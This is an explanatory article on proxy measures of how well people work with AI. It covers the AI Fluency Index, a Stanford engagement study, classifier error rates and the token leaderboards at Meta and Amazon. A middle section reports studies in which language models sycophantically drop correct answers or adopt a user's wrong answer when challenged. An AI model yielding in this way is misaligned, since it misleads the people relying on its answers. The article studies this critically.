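# Proxy Measures of How Well People Work with AI

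## What a proxy measure of human-AI work is

People now do a great deal of work with AI systems. They ask for a draft, check it, correct it and pass it on. Employers, AI companies and researchers want to know how well people do this, and especially whether they notice when the AI is wrong. Nobody can observe that directly across thousands of users, so evaluators record something they can see, such as how many follow-up questions a person asks, how often she accepts the AI's advice, or how long the task takes. A proxy measure is an observable quantity like these, used in place of the target quality, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

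Suppose a manager who is deciding whether to sign a service agreement asks a chatbot to summarise the payment terms. The chatbot answers that payment follows a schedule in a separate statement of services, and that the customer must pay invoices within 45 days of receiving them. Both points are correct, but the answer leaves out a clause under which late payment can lead to suspension of the service. The chatbot's answer comes from *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to illustrate how lawyers grade AI output about contracts.

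A log of the manager's chat would contain her request, the answer, the time of each message, any follow-up question she typed and any thumbs-up she clicked. It would also show the number of tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that companies use to measure and bill AI use. It would leave out most of the work of checking a contract, which happens in the contract itself or in the reader's head. Enguehard and colleagues asked four lawyers how they review another lawyer's output. Between them, the lawyers described comparing each sentence with the matching clause, opening the citations, searching the contract for key words to find anything the answer had left out, and scrolling through the whole document one last time.

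Suppose two managers receive the same AI summary of a contract. One types "Are you sure?", gets a yes, and forwards the summary to a colleague. The other types nothing more, spends half an hour reading the contract, and adds a clause the summary had left out. Only the first manager's check appears in the log, so she looks like the more careful of the two. But as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) points out, a request for confirmation may only send the person back to the system that made the claim.

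### Five target qualities

"Working well with AI" covers at least five different things, and a measure of one can be useless for another.

The most obvious thing to measure is the quality of the joint result, such as whether a summary is correct and complete after both the person and the AI have worked on it. This can be compared with what each could have done alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines complementary performance as the team being more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) writes the condition as L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)), where L is the loss, a score that is higher for worse results. The inequality is deliberately strict, because a pair that only matches its better member has gained nothing from the effort of coordinating. Suppose a manager alone would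 find 70 of the 100 obligations in a contract, the AI alone 90, and the two together 85. The AI has helped her, but she would have done better to forward its summary unchanged. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than the better of the two.

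A good result doesn't show that a person can catch the AI's errors, since the AI may not have made any. People can follow AI advice more than is warranted (over-reliance) or less than is warranted (under-reliance). Researchers commonly test for over-reliance by checking whether a person accepts wrong advice, and for under-reliance by checking whether they reject correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that neither trust ratings nor agreement with the AI is enough to show which of these is happening.

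Some errors are also much harder to catch than others. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission. A reader can check an invented citation against the record, but nothing in the text points to an omission, so the only way to find it is to redo the work the AI was supposed to save. Omissions may also be the larger problem. Lawyers who analyzed one set of AI answers about contracts point by point for Enguehard and colleagues marked 857 points as missing and 24 as incorrect. Those models are now old, and the balance may have shifted. But a test that plants only false statements would not measure how well people catch omissions, the kind of error the manager faced.

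Human effort is the time and attention the person spends. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) reports sessions with the same quality rating that differed about 70-fold in interaction cost, a weighted count of the text that the person and the AI produced. The manager who forwarded the summary spent very little effort, but low effort is good only if the result holds up.

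Another outcome is the ability the person keeps. The manager may have to handle the next contract without a chatbot, or judge whether the chatbot's next summary is plausible. Peh and colleagues draw on an older distinction between effects *with* a technology, which are what people achieve while using it, and effects *of* a technology, which are the lasting changes in people from using it. Evaluators can measure the latter through unassisted performance, which is how well the person later does a similar task without the AI.

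Responsible use of the output begins when the summary leaves the chat, and includes telling colleagues that an AI drafted the text and thinking about who will act on it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) lists 24 behaviours of safe and effective collaboration, but its chat data could not show 13 of them, including behaviours like these. In court work, some of this is a duty. Williams describes a model rule that New York judges may adopt, under which a signature on an AI-assisted filing certifies that the signer reviewed it carefully. The signature is also a proxy, because someone can sign a filing without reviewing it carefully.

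The two managers come out differently on each quality once a few more details are filled in.

| Target quality | Manager who asked "Are you sure?" | Manager who opened the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Joint result | One important clause missing | Complete |
| Catching AI errors | Missed the omission | Found the omission |
| Human effort | Four minutes | Half an hour |
| Ability kept | Cannot explain the terms a week later | Can explain them |
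| Responsible use | Told her colleague that an AI wrote the summary and nobody had checked it | Passed it off as entirely her own work |

Neither manager does better on every row, so a single score would have to weigh the rows against each other. The right weighting depends on the job. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes, for instance, that evaluations of oversight work should prioritize error detection and sustained attention, while evaluations of AI-drafted documents should look at quality gains and ease of revision.

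### Validity and reliability

Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes intelligence, teacher effectiveness and socioeconomic status as unobservable theoretical constructs, which researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Income, for example, is a common proxy for socioeconomic status. Ranking people by income correctly puts a chief executive above a barista, but it puts a wealthy artist with a small income far too low.

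Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it claims to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, and that evaluators have to support claims about it with argument and evidence. Peh and colleagues add that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, a count of follow-up questions is a good measure of how many follow-up questions people ask, but interpreting it as a measure of critical thinking requires further support.

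Psychometricians, who specialize in psychological and educational testing, have names for two ways that label could be wrong. Construct under-representation means the measure leaves out part of the quality, as a count of questions leaves out the half hour in the contract. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score varies with something other than the quality, such as how chatty a person is. This second fault can do harm. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models in US healthcare that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care, and one such model picked out too few of them for extra help.

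Reliability, a more modest property, means that a measure gives the same result when repeated. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so a measure with little random error has a reliability close to 1. One statistical model of teacher effectiveness lacked this consistency, giving an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill hardly changes that fast, so the score was a poor guide to his teaching, whatever caused the jump.

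The opposite case, a measure that is consistent but wrong, is easier to overlook, partly because of the name "true score". T is only the average that endless repetitions would give, and it may not equal the target quality. We can split T into the target quality, Q, and whatever else the instrument consistently picks up, B, so that X = Q + B + E. Averaging over many repetitions shrinks E towards zero but doesn't change B. For example, men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more than women. A man asked again a week later will probably give the same inflated number, so the measure is reliable, but the average of a hundred such answers would still overstate his height.

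This mistake is easy to make with chat logs because they are so large. A program that counts follow-up questions gives the same count every time, and a million conversations are enough to estimate the average to within a fraction of a percent. But neither consistency nor precision shows whether anyone caught an error. To find that out, evaluators have to compare the proxy with the target in a setting where they can observe both. One way is to insert a known mistake, called a seeded error, and see whether the people who ask more questions are the ones who find it.

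### Five ways a proxy and its target come apart

The relevant behaviour often happens outside the chat. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help and used a browser extension to record which other pages they opened. Some participants checked elsewhere regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. An evaluator who saw only the chat could not have told the two groups apart.

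A third factor may drive both the proxy and the target. If a contract is long and a lot of money depends on it, a manager will probably ask the chatbot more questions and also read the contract more closely. Across many sessions, questions and caught errors then rise together, even if the questions don't help catch errors. If a firm read this pattern as cause and effect and told its staff to ask more questions, they would ask more but might not catch more errors.

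The people or tasks measured are sometimes not representative. The 489,283 exchanges that Biswas and Lin analysed come from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to a research collection. A manager working on a confidential contract would be unlikely to do either. Experiments can also have this problem, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about convenience samples and short tasks that do not resemble real work.

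The measurements can also be wrong. Half a million exchanges are too many for people to read, so large studies use a behaviour classifier, a language model that labels a conversation as showing or not showing a behaviour. A human reviewer who read samples of the labels in Biswas and Lin's study agreed with 89% of those for "checking" the AI's answer and 92% of those for "challenging" it. These figures show how often the classifier raised false alarms, but not how many real checks it missed. If it misses more of them in one kind of conversation than in another, it will produce a false difference between the two.

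Finally, a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for raising it, an observation known as Goodhart's law. If the firm pays a bonus for follow-up questions, both managers will learn to type "Are you sure?" after every answer. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article about monetary policy in the United Kingdom that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them as instruments of control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

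Unlike the other four problems, Goodhart's law takes effect only once people have an incentive to score well on the measure. Unseen checking, common causes, selected samples and faulty classifiers can all distort a measure from the start, and a careful validation study might find them. But a study might correctly show that employees who asked more follow-up questions caught more errors, and the finding could still stop holding within months of the firm adding follow-up questions to its performance reviews.

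## Behaviours in chat logs: the AI Fluency Index

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, published on February 23, 2026, estimates how well people work with the company's chatbot, Claude, from what they type to it. For example, it counts follow-up questions. The Index draws on a framework that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with Anthropic. The framework groups 24 behaviours of safe and effective collaboration under four headings: Delegation (deciding what to hand to the AI), Description (telling it what you want), Discernment (evaluating what comes back) and Diligence (taking responsibility for the result).

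Anthropic could observe only 11 of the 24 behaviours in a chat. To count them, the company took 9,830 conversations from one week on Claude.ai, each with several exchanges, and ran a separate classifier for each behaviour. Each classifier gave one yes or no for the whole conversation, so a conversation in which the user questioned Claude once counts the same as one in which the user did so ten times.

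The main text dates the sample to January 2026. A footnote in Anthropic's original version gives the dates as January 20–26, 2025, but the year is 2026 in a later Anthropic copy, so 2025 is probably a typo.

| Behaviour | Heading | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | Description | 85.7% |
| Clarifies goal before asking for help | Delegation | 51.1% |
| Provides examples of what good looks like | Description | 41.1% |
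| Specifies format and structure | Description | 30% |
| Sets interaction mode (how Claude should behave) | Description | 30% |
| Communicates tone and style preferences | Description | 22.7% |
| Identifies when the AI might be missing context | Discernment | 20.3% |
| Defines the audience | Description | 17.6% |
| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | Discernment | 15.8% |
| Consults the AI on approach before execution | Delegation | 10.1% |
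| Checks facts and claims that matter | Discernment | 8.7% |

The headings in the table follow Tessl, a website whose third-party tool scores people's own sessions against the same framework. Tessl's list also shows the 13 behaviours that the Index leaves out, including all of those under Diligence. The omitted behaviours include deciding whether a task suits AI, detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), recognising bias, disclosing the AI's involvement, and verifying and testing outputs before sharing them.

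Anthropic acknowledges that the missing behaviours are arguably among the most consequential. Detecting hallucinations and testing outputs before sharing them are probably the two most relevant items on the list for an evaluator who wants to know whether people catch the AI's errors. Tessl's tool uses a language model to look for both in session logs, so the line between visible and invisible behaviour is partly a choice. But the tool can only find checking that leaves a trace in the log.

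Anthropic tested the stability of its results by comparing them across days of the week and six languages. Most behaviours varied by 1 to 5 percentage points between days, and by 3 points or fewer between languages. This consistency is good evidence of reliability, but not of validity.

### Iteration and the length of a conversation

The main result is that conversations with iteration also showed more of the other ten behaviours, on average 2.67 against 1.33 in conversations without it. Anthropic describes iteration as building on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response. The gap was widest for behaviours that evaluate Claude's answers. When conversations included iteration, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning (17.9% against 3.2%) and four times as likely to point out missing context.

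Part of the link between iterating and questioning Claude's reasoning comes from how the two behaviours are defined. If a manager writes "That can't be right, clause 9 says 30 days", she is both questioning Claude's reasoning and refining its answer, so two classifiers can count the same message. A conversation counts as non-iterating only if the user took the first response and moved on, which leaves little room for questioning. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and ask follow-up questions, but this overlap makes the link weaker evidence that iterating makes people more critical.

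Length could produce much of the rest. Suppose that every user has the same small chance p of questioning Claude in any given turn. The chance that questioning appears at least once in a conversation of n turns is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of questioning on each turn, is 2%, questioning appears in about 8% of 4-turn conversations and 22% of 12-turn conversations. The difference arises because people in the longer conversations had more opportunities to question, not because they were more critical.

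We can also use the formula to find how large a difference in length would explain the whole gap. Going from 3.2% to 17.9% takes about six times as many opportunities, since ln(1 − 0.179) / ln(1 − 0.032) ≈ 6.1. A conversation doesn't have to be six times as long to offer six times as many opportunities, because a user can only question a reply after receiving one. A conversation with two user messages offers one opportunity, and one with seven offers six. Anthropic does not report the average length of conversations in the two groups, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain after controlling for length.

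The other behaviours fit this account fairly well. People tend to state their goals, examples and preferred format early on, so conversation length should matter less for these behaviours. They were only about twice as common in iterating conversations. Harder tasks might explain some of that remaining difference, since a person drafting a complicated contract has more to specify at the start and more to fix afterwards. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, written for teams, raises this possibility as a question.

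Comparing conversations of equal length on similar tasks would help to separate these explanations. So would reporting each behaviour per turn.

### Less questioning of finished-looking output

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations directed Claude more and visibly evaluated its output less.

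| Behaviour | With artifact | Without artifact | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Specifies format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Provides examples | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Iterates and refines | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Questions reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |

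The last three differences are small in percentage points because the behaviours are rare to begin with. Fact-checking, for example, was 40% less common in relative terms. With 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others, the differences are about three to five standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

This result is in one way more informative than the result about iteration, because conversation length can't easily explain it. Conversations with more iteration generally had more questioning, but artifact conversations had more iteration and less questioning. The result also shows that iteration is a poor stand-in for critical evaluation, since the two moved in opposite directions when people were producing something to use.

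Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished. That alone should have led them to stop asking for changes, but they asked for more. People might still keep adjusting the layout of a polished report without questioning its claims. An experiment could test this by giving people the same text, with the same errors, either as a formatted document or as plain chat, and counting the errors they find.

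Anthropic also suggests that artifacts tend to involve tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a user interface. The mix of tasks could in principle account for the entire difference. Suppose that people check facts in 12% of conversations about factual matters and 2% of conversations about design, whether or not there is an artifact. If factual matters made up 72% of ordinary conversations and 35% of artifact conversations, the overall rates would be 9.2% and 5.5%, as in the table. Those shares are invented, but a breakdown by task would show whether the mix of tasks matters in this way. If lawyers who ask for a contract as a document check fewer facts than lawyers who ask about the same contract in plain chat, the mix of tasks can't be the reason.

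Anthropic also points out that users may evaluate artifacts outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. This is very plausible for software. A user who pastes an error message into the chat after a program crashes has tested the output, but a classifier may well record her message only as refinement. That would raise the measured rate of iteration and lower the measured rate of questioning, which is the pattern Anthropic found.

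Anthropic's later piece, *Getting good at Claude*, acknowledges that the company's indicators miss some of this checking, since nobody types "is this right?" when they can simply look. It adds that looking catches only visible errors. Code that runs may still take the wrong approach, and a report that reads well may cite the wrong source. So even if most users test their artifacts, they could be missing errors that a question about Claude's assumptions would have revealed, though the chat data can't show how often this happens.

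### What classifier errors do to rare behaviours

All these percentages depend on the classifiers. Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4, to label the behaviours. To check the initial filter, a person reviewed 200 chats it had removed and found that none would have qualified for any behaviour. Anthropic gives no error rates for the 11 classifiers themselves.

Two error rates matter here. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

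reported rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose users check facts in 5% of conversations, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In every 100 conversations, it correctly flags 4.5 of the 5 that contain fact-checking and wrongly flags 4.75 of the other 95. The reported rate is therefore 9.25%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged conversations contain no fact-checking.

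False positives distort the figures for rare behaviours most, because more conversations lack the behaviour and can be wrongly flagged. Fact-checking is the rarest behaviour in the Index, at 8.7%. If its classifier's specificity were as low as 91.3%, false positives alone could produce the whole figure.

Labelling errors can also create apparent differences between groups. Suppose the true rate is 5% everywhere and sensitivity is 90%, but specificity is 95% in ordinary chats and 99% in artifact chats, perhaps because messages about code rarely resemble fact-checking. The reported rates would then be 9.25% and 5.45%, almost exactly what Anthropic found. The artifact result may still be right, but a four-point difference between groups calls for checking the labels in each group, and a few hundred conversations labelled by hand would help considerably.

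### Stakes and engagement in the Stanford study

In a larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) examined how Claude users' engagement changes with the importance of the task. The study covered 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis for them with Clio, a tool that labels and groups conversations so that researchers see only totals, not the chats.

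Instead of a yes or no for each behaviour, the classifier picked the user's main way of engaging with the output:

- direct use, where the user takes the output with no edits or follow-up questions
- understand, where she asks for explanations or further detail
- adapt, where she significantly reworks the output for her own purposes
- critique, where she takes a critical stance and asks for specific changes
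- reject, where she visibly disengages

The classifier also sorted each task into one of four tiers according to how hard the outcome is to undo, who will see it and how much harm an error could do. A personal note is "ephemeral" and a regulatory filing is "high stakes".

People engaged more actively when more was at stake, up to a point. Direct use fell from 21% in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. Adapting rose from 46% in the lowest tier to 49% in the second and 60% in the third, then fell to 52% in the highest. Asking for explanations fell to 11% in the third tier, then rose to 21% in the highest.

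Shao and colleagues interpret that jump in two ways. In their results, they write that users of high-stakes output "scrutinize output most closely before relying on it". In their conclusion, they warn that adapting and critiquing decline in the top tier, and that human oversight might weaken where it matters most. The numbers are compatible with both interpretations, because the label "asks for explanations" covers both a manager who is testing whether Claude can justify its reading of a clause and a manager who doesn't understand the clause and will accept whatever Claude tells her.

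Conversation length in the study also varied with the task, averaging 6.5 turns in the lowest tier and 12.4 in the highest. If a behaviour had a constant 2% chance of appearing in each turn, that difference alone would raise the share of conversations containing it from 12% to 22% on a yes-or-no measure like those in the Index. Choosing one main mode per conversation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because direct use by definition involves no follow-up questions and so becomes less likely as a conversation gets longer.

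The researchers checked the classifier's labels on only 10 conversations for each facet (Clio's word for an attribute such as engagement or stakes). They took the conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and labelled them by hand for comparison. The classifier's accuracy was 56% at first. They then revised its instructions until it reached 100% on the same 10 conversations.

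Reading the disagreements and rewriting unclear definitions is a sensible way to develop a classifier. But the final 100% is weak evidence of its accuracy on other conversations, because the researchers had tuned the instructions to those ten. Even ten fresh conversations would have been too few. A classifier that is right 74% of the time gets ten out of ten about once in twenty attempts (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The sample also has to cover all five kinds of engagement, and if rejection makes up 2% of conversations, a random sample of ten will usually contain none.

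Shao and colleagues also measured how evenly the labels were spread across the categories, using normalised entropy, H / log K, where H is the entropy of the labels and K is the number of categories. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Engagement scored 0.80, so the classifier was at least distinguishing between conversations. But a classifier that chose labels at random would score close to 1, so a high score is not evidence that the labels are right. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels against the Claude conversations, and they expect some misclassification.

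### Do these behaviours go with better results?

Neither of these studies recorded whether the work turned out well. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) tried to assess this in about 27,000 WildChat conversations, using labels modelled on Anthropic's. It used one language model to count 17 fluency behaviours in each conversation and rate the user's overall fluency from 1 to 4, and other models to check for signs that the AI had failed the user.

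At least one sign of failure appeared in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations, compared with 24% of the least fluent users'. Potts and Sudhof explain that fluent users attempt harder tasks and object when something goes wrong, which makes the failure visible. The least fluent users more often left with a wrong or unhelpful answer and gave no sign of having noticed.

To separate these influences, Potts and Sudhof fitted a statistical model to the 20,969 conversations that remained after they had set aside two unusual groups. Apart from an adjustment for the subject area, it was

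log-odds of success = 2.087 + 0.111 × fluency rating − 0.236 × turns − 0.517 × task complexity − 0.005 × number of fluency behaviours

The overall rating helped slightly. The number of behaviours, which is closest to what the Index reports, made no detectable difference once the model included the other factors. This result is weaker evidence against counting behaviours than it seems, because the rating already reflects them and the result only shows what the count adds beyond that.

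The number of turns has a much larger effect. For a user with a fluency rating of 3, a task of complexity 2 and three fluency behaviours, the formula gives a 61% chance of success in a 4-turn conversation and 19% in a 12-turn one. Failures probably lengthen conversations more often than the reverse, because people keep writing when the AI gets things wrong. A long, iterative chat can therefore be a sign of trouble as easily as a sign of skill. Long chats may also cause some failures. An article about the Index on the news site The Decoder cites research in which answers get worse as irrelevant material builds up in a conversation.

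Potts and Sudhof count a conversation as a success if it shows no sign of failure. If Claude misreads a clause and the manager gets it corrected, the conversation counts as a failure, but it counts as a success if she doesn't notice the mistake and the labelling models don't flag it. A measure of success taken from the transcript can therefore penalise people for catching errors, which is the skill evaluators are looking for. Evaluators could run a better test by seeding errors and checking whether the people the classifiers rate as fluent are the ones who catch them.

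### When questioning makes a correct answer worse

The Index treats questioning as good, which it surely is in moderation. But language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, part of a tendency to give way to users that researchers call sycophancy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

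More recent tests show that the size of the effect varies widely with the model and the question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests several openly available models, including Llama 3.1. When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When they had the right answer and the user instead proposed a specific wrong one, they switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. These models are well behind the current best. Three Chinese models did much better in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026). After a user stated a false belief, their share of correct answers fell by at most 5.2 percentage points, and one model with reasoning switched on hardly changed.

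A challenge can also help, by prompting the model to correct a mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive". Say that the model is right with probability A, that a challenge overturns a fraction r of its correct answers, and that it repairs a fraction g of its wrong ones. If the user goes with the final answer, accuracy after the challenge is

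A × (1 − r) + (1 − A) × g

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and, when challenged, gives up 10% of its correct answers (r) and corrects 50% of its wrong ones (g). Challenging every answer lowers its accuracy from 90% to 86%, because it has many more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. A user who challenges only the answers that look doubtful to her does better. If half of those are wrong, accuracy on them rises from 50% to 70%.

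How useful it is to challenge an AI depends on when people do it, and they have to be more selective as models get better. The Index's wording reflects this by describing the behaviour as questioning when the AI's reasoning doesn't hold up. But to label this correctly, a classifier would have to know whether the reasoning held up, and Anthropic does not say whether its classifier tried to judge that.

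Researchers disagree about how often models repair their mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that on short factual questions, challenges without new information led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. In that case r is positive, g is close to zero, and asking "Are you sure?" can only do harm. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between harm and repair depends on how much the model may write before it answers. With enough room to reason, it can correct itself even when the challenge adds no information. Current chatbots usually have that room, so the first result may not apply to them.

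This complicates one of the more encouraging findings from Stanford. Shao and colleagues found that when a conversation ran into difficulty and the user challenged the model's reasoning, the outcome was productive in 81.5% of cases, among the highest rates for any response. However, a language model judged from the transcript whether the outcome was productive. If Claude gives up a correct reading of a contract and thanks the manager for the correction, the exchange may look like progress, and the manager can only discover the mistake by checking the contract.

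### The case for a baseline

Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits. Its sample probably leans towards early adopters, covers one week and one product, and leaves out single-message chats. The yes-or-no labels miss partial examples, and users may check claims in their heads without this showing in the chat. Anthropic also stresses that its findings are correlations, which a common factor such as task complexity could explain. It presents the Index mainly as a baseline for tracking changes over time.

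This is a reasonable defence, because a biased measure can still track change. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high will still correctly show a three-kilo loss. If a measurement is X = Q + B + E, where Q is the target quality, B the consistent bias and E random error, comparing two large samples removes most of E, and also removes B if B has stayed the same.

With chat logs, B is unlikely to stay the same for long. As models improve, people have less reason to question them, so a fall in questioning could mean that users have become careless or that Claude makes fewer mistakes. People also move to other products, where the pattern can differ. In a follow-up, Anthropic extended the Index to Claude Code, its programming agent, and Claude Cowork, an agent for other kinds of work. It reported that iteration was the behaviour that went most reliably with the others in chat, while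 in the two agents it was stating a clear goal at the start. A change of classifier could also shift the results, unless Anthropic relabels some of the old conversations with the new one.

The same follow-up, which brings the total to over 50,000 conversations, reports that people get better at describing what they want as they gain experience with Claude, but their Discernment does not improve. Anthropic concludes that Discernment has to be taught. That may be right, but Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. They may succeed because they give better instructions, or because they have learned to check Claude's work outside the chat. If they have learned to check it there, their discernment did grow and the Index did not capture it.

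People are also starting to use the Index for training and self-assessment. One exercise in Anthropic's discussion guide requires participants to send at least three follow-up messages before they consider a piece of work complete. This may be useful training, but anyone who follows the rule will count as iterating, whatever the messages contain. Anthropic's *The 4 Ds of AI Fluency Behavioral Indicators* includes a prompt for Claude to produce a personal scorecard from a user's recent chats, and describes the result as exploratory and "not a formal assessment". Hobbs's *Getting Feedback from Claude* lists the strengths identified in such an exercise, including checking facts and noticing faulty reasoning.

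An employer would need to be much more cautious with such a score than Anthropic is with its averages. If a typical user has an 8.7% chance of visibly checking a fact in any one conversation, there is a 16% chance that she will not visibly check any in 20 conversations (0.913^20 ≈ 0.16). In a team of 50 equally careful people, about eight would appear never to check facts after 20 conversations each.

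## Token and message counts: company leaderboards and a test of interaction cost

In early 2026, leaderboards at Meta and Amazon ranked individual employees by how many tokens they used, a much cruder measure than anything in the Index. Some executives treated high token use as the sign of a good engineer. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Neither offered supporting data. Driving up token use soon became known as "tokenmaxxing".

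### Two leaderboards

A Meta employee built the company's best-known leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", on the intranet using company data. It tracked more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Over 30 days, staff used more than 60 trillion tokens, and the top user averaged 281 billion.

If the 281 billion tokens cover the same 30 days, they average about 108,000 per second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly a novel every second, which is faster than anyone reads or writes. Totals like this come from software agents, which work through many steps on their own and resend most of the earlier conversation to the model at each step.

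The board closed two days after the news site The Information reported on it. According to the closing notice, the reason was that the board's data had been shared outside the company. Meta said it had not asked the employee to take the board down.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether token use affected appraisals. Claudeonomics was unofficial, but Meta also had an official token dashboard aimed at software engineers, and its head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. According to WIRED, employees' usage correlated with labels such as "AI Native". In September, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the new rules a clarification and said the labels had never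 played a part in reviews, but that some employees disagreed.

In July, about two dozen employees sued Meta over its May layoffs. They claim that usage metrics counted against people who had been on medical or parental leave and couldn't use the tools. Meta rejects the claim, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026). The alleged fault is that a usage total over a fixed period reflects time at work as well as habits.

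Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. According to Amazon, as reported in *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), employees built the leaderboard, and it was still in beta, with only some staff using it. But the company also pressed staff to use AI. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking tokens on internal leaderboards.

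Some employees responded by using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching the counts anyway, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

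Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29. The company said the board had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools, but employees suspected it was shut down because of cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon switched to a measure called "normalised deployments", which heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* describes as how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. In October, Amazon issued new guidance asking engineers to judge AI by its results for customers, the business and the team. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), Amazon still considers token use a potentially useful signal, but warns that making it a target may add cost or complexity.

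The evidence of gaming comes almost entirely from employees talking to reporters. It is enough to show that gaming happened at both companies, but neither company has published an estimate of how many tokens the gaming wasted.

### The case for counting use

The best argument for counting tokens applies when a company has just introduced AI tools. At that stage, an employer mainly wants to know whether people have tried the tools, and a token count measures that almost directly, even if it has faults as a measure of skill. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon's situation didn't sound healthy, but he also said that most people won't try something new without an incentive.

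For judging how well people work with AI, the useful part of a token leaderboard is the bottom. The difference between an employee who used no tokens last month and one who used a million is probably meaningful, because the employee who used none may need training or access. The difference between one billion and ten billion is much harder to interpret, but a leaderboard draws attention to the top.

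A token count of zero doesn't necessarily mean that someone isn't using AI. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied 584 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes software for programmers. Of these, 178 had no recorded use of coding agents, but the company's system didn't record chatbots or other assistants, so some of them may have been using those. In the weeks before the token data begin, the 178 had also saved slightly more changes to the code than the recorded users, though the difference could be due to chance.

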